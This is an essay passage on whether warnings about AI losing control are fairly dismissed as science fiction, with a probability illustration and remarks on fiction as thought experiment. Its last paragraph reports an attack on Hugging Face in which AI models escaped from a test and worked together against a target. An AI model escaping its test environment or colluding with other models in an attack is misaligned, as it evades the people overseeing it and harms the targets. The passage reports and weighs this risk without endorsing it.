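People who call a warning "science fiction" sometimes mean only that nothing like it has happened yet. That is useful to know, but it was also true of every technology before somebody built it. At other times they mean that the person giving the warning got the idea from a film. A film is no reason to believe a warning, but the warning may still be true, so we still have to check it. The objection hardly applies to Amodei, who pointed to an actual attack.

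The film version of a danger is also less probable than the danger itself, because every added detail is one more thing that has to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that there were a 10% chance of humans losing control of AI, and that if they did, there were a 1% chance of robots marching into cities. The chance of marching robots would then be 0.1%. Trump could be right to dismiss them, and the chance of losing control in some other way would still be 9.9%.

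The comparison with fiction is fair when it prompts people who find a takeover likely to ask how much of that feeling comes from films. Vivid scenes are easy to remember, and people tend to overestimate the probability of things they can easily picture.

Sarah Dillon, who helped lead the AI narratives project, argues in the University of Cambridge's article that people shouldn't dismiss stories just because they are fiction. She calls them thought experiments and "an important dataset". They are useful as thought experiments because a novelist may notice a possibility that engineers have missed, or work out what living with it would be like. As a dataset, they record what people have imagined about machines, so reading more of them won't show how often real machines disobey.

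The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI models can escape from a test and work together against a target, which many people would once have called science fiction. It does not show that they could take over the internet, let alone destroy humanity. To judge those claims, officials need to know how fast the models are improving, how well networks can be defended, and whether developers can detect and stop an attack in time. A president frightened by the Entity in a film needs the same information before deciding what to do.
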